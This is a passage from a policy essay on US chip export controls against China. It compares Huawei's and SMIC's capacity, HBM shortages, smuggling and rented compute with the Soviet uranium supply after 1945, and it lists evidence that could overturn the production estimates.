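Lithography is the longer-term problem. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that manufactures Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doubts that China will produce its own before 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC can improve a little with its older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower and more expensive. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, quotes an estimate that export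 controls have held SMIC to the "low tens of thousands" of advanced wafers a month, rather than the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

China has more compute than its factories make, because its companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's compute. Its world total of 20 million must predate most of the 2026 chips, since Nvidia alone will add more than that this year. China's share has probably fallen unless its companies have gained access to several million more.

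Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7% of the world's largest AI data centre, which must then have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would provide less than that.

### Found ore and manufactured chips

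The Saxon uranium lay under an old silver mine, and the Soviets had a working mine within seven months of sending a search party. China's engineers, by contrast, have to learn to make HBM and lithography machines, and then to make them reliably in large numbers. This is the main reason to expect the chip controls to last longer than the attempt to control ore.

Manufacturing ability can also spread to new countries. A country with no lithography industry can build one if it spends enough money and time, whereas a country with no uranium deposits would have to import uranium however good its miners were. AI Frontiers therefore calls the present dominance of a few companies temporary. Market shares do not show how long it will last, because TSMC's share of advanced production measures what factories make now, just as Groves's 97% measured what mines were producing in 1945.

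The US government also knows more about its rival's chip supply than Groves knew about Soviet uranium. His geologists could not enter the Soviet Union, and the mines there were secret. Today the main chipmakers publish product plans, and analysts can examine a chip or use satellite photographs to measure a data centre's cooling equipment, as Epoch did at Horinger.

But knowing who makes the chips is not enough to know who ends up with them. When specialists took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found that TSMC had made the processors and Samsung and SK Hynix had made the memory. Parts from three of the industry's most closely watched companies had reached a restricted customer, presumably through intermediaries. The November rule's provisions for chip factories are meant to prevent this from happening again.

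*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that manufacturers could make diversion harder by designing chips to report their location, or to stop working without regular permission. Nobody could build such controls into pitchblende. Location reporting would help against smuggling but would not affect the chips China makes itself.

The Soviet Union needed a fixed amount of uranium for its first bomb, whatever the Americans were doing, but the compute a Chinese AI company needs depends on which American models it is trying to match. Matching the newest ones means keeping up with American companies that use more compute each year, while matching last year's may take less compute each year because algorithms and chips keep improving. Controls are therefore more likely to keep China from equalling the leader than to keep it from reaching any particular capability.

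### Poor ore and slower chips

Soviet miners made up for poor ore by digging more of it. Huawei can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. At the average power of Huawei's 2026 chips, matching Nvidia's output would take

23,000,000 ÷ (880,000 ÷ 1,500,000) = about 39 million chips,

or 26 times as many as Huawei is going to make.

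Substituting quantity for quality works less well for chips than it did for ore. Once a mill has extracted the uranium, a ton from Central Asia is as good as a ton from the Congo. A thousand slow chips do less work than a hundred chips that are ten times as fast, because they spend more of their time waiting for data from each other. Huawei's software is also less mature, so users get less of the chips' theoretical computing power.

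Using more chips also takes more memory, which Huawei lacks, whereas Stalin's government could conscript the labour it used to overcome poor ore. Epoch estimates that Nvidia already gets nearly three times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, and that this will rise to nine times by 2028. Even if Chinese factories produce much more HBM by then, Huawei will get less compute from it than Nvidia would.

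Money is a smaller obstacle. Epoch assumes prices of $20,000 for the best Ascend chip of 2026 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. The Soviet Union accepted a much larger cost disadvantage in Saxony, where uranium cost about 27 times what the Manhattan Project had paid for Congolese uranium. China's government could easily afford the extra cost of its own chips if its factories could make enough of them.

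Programmers can also get more out of the chips they have, much as Soviet chemists learned to recover uranium from poorer rock. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to meet the export rules of the time. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which meant writing code at a lower level than Nvidia's usual software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage of chips probably encouraged many such innovations. American companies can also adopt the published innovations and run them on far more chips, so efficiency does more to help China reach a given standard than to help it take the lead.

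### Saxony and rented computers

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones, although Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Efficient training and foreign sources of compute each explain some of this. The real gap is wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

Chinese companies rent a large supply of computing power in data centres abroad, somewhat as the Soviet Union drew a large supply of uranium from Saxony. ChinaTalk finds that computers these companies reach through the internet, together with domestic chips, account for most of China's compute. Soviet troops controlled Saxony, and the Western powers had no means short of war to stop the mining. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, however, wants to keep buying American chips, so Washington can threaten the rented supply with a regulation,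 as it did in November.

Smuggled and stockpiled parts are more like the oxide that the Soviets took from Germany. They are already in China, where no new rule can bring them back, and they have likewise filled a gap while domestic production grew. But Kurchatov needed his stock for only two reactors, and by the time he had used it, the mines were producing more than enough. Huawei is using up its stock while Chinese HBM is still scarce. Unlike uranium, chips also lose value as faster ones appear.

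Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Using only domestic memory, it could manage 1%. Smuggling therefore matters to Chinese companies, even if it could not make China the equal of the United States.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers to many questions, has no good counterpart in the uranium story. It gives the developer some of the benefit of the rival's compute without the chips. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American bomb, but they could not copy the plutonium. Chip controls do not directly stop distillation, but they affect what happens afterwards, because a company needs chips to run its model for millions of customers, regardless of how it trained the model.

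### Delay and replacement

The Council on Foreign Relations has published one of the stronger arguments that the controls are working. It argues that Huawei cannot close the gap with Nvidia and that China's chip shortage will get worse as demand grows. It estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so this would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. On this evidence, allowing sales of one older type of chip could give China that computing power two or three years sooner.

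Elsewhere, CFR overstates its case by claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch's figure for Huawei in 2026 would be 88 million H100 equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year. CFR may have started from a much smaller number, such as chips made without any foreign parts, but on Epoch's figures the claim is wrong. A twenty-sixfold increase would match Nvidia's present output, though Huawei is very unlikely to achieve that by 2027.

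How much a delay is worth depends on what happens during it. The American AI company Anthropic argued in 2025 that the time for strict controls was "now—not later", because powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage. If that is right, a three-year delay could secure that advantage for the United States even if China caught up completely afterwards. If AI instead improves gradually, with no decisive moment, China could use the same three years to build its own industry. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial reason to favour the controls.

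The opposing case is that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. AI Frontiers argues that they encourage buyers to find substitutes and give the imposing country only a limited time before competitors catch up. There is considerable evidence of substitution. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, says the two companies are set to dominate the AI server market as Nvidia retreats. In August analysts expected domestic chips to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

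These figures show that Chinese companies are buying Chinese chips, but not that China has enough of them. Domestic producers could have 90% of a market that is much smaller than it would be if Nvidia could sell freely. The figures also do not show how much of the growth is due to the controls. Hugging Face notes only that the controls and faster Chinese production have coincided, and the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry anyway.

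Chinese developers seem to prefer foreign chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. So without the controls, Huawei would probably have had fewer customers and less money to improve its products.

The two cases are compatible, because controls can leave China with much less compute in 2026 and a larger chip industry in 2035 than it would otherwise have had. The disagreement is about which of those years matters more and how fast Chinese factories can fill orders for HBM and better processors. Huawei's chip output is nearly doubling this year, but Soviet uranium supply doubled or tripled every year from 1946 to 1949, and Nvidia's output is growing too.

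### Evidence that would contradict the estimates

In 1947 the Soviet Union ordered much more calcium than it could have used with the uranium the Americans thought it had. The same kind of evidence today would be a purchase, a product or a building too large for the memory or processing power analysts think China has.

HBM is the best place to look because so much depends on it. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, but that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. This could be an early sign of a factory that outsiders have missed, but it could equally be smuggled memory or the modest Chinese production that Epoch already includes. The number of chips Huawei delivers would help to distinguish these explanations. Epoch's estimates allow for about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, the model that needs new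 HBM, in 2026. If Huawei delivered twice as many, some of the memory would have to come from a source that Epoch has not counted.

Analysts could also watch for orders of parts that are useful only with HBM. The memory and the processor sit together on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine connections. A company buying interposers for a million chips a year would presumably expect to have enough HBM for them. As with the calcium, analysts would need to find out why it expected that.

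Huawei's sales are a rough check on Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips, and they do not suggest hidden production. Its $12 billion in chip revenue works out to $8,000 a chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for the best model. If 320,000 chips sold for $20,000 each, the other 1.18 million would have averaged only about $4,700. Either most of Huawei's chips are cheap or it is selling fewer than Epoch thinks. The check is weak because Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, including Horinger, and may not count them as sales.

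Prices suggest a real shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (September 2026), a Russian report, found that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% because memory from the world's main producers had become so expensive. Manufacturers with plenty of cheap Chinese memory would have had less reason to raise prices, although they might have done so simply because customers would pay.

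The stalled H200 sales are harder to interpret. If China were desperate for compute, its regulators might have approved the purchases at once. Their hesitation could mean that China has more chips than Americans believe. It could also mean that the government is willing to accept a shortage for a few years to guarantee customers for Huawei. In that case, the estimates of Chinese output could be right, and Americans may have misjudged Chinese policy instead.

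Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese chips can train very large models despite their poor software. Meituan's claim is consistent with the production estimates, since 50,000 chips are about 3% of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

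Taking apart a Chinese-made chip could test the assumed limit on lithography. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to reach about 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and does not expect anything denser than a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade. If a teardown in 2027 found 200 million per square millimetre in a single layer, that would mean SMIC had obtained better machines or found a much better way to use its old ones.
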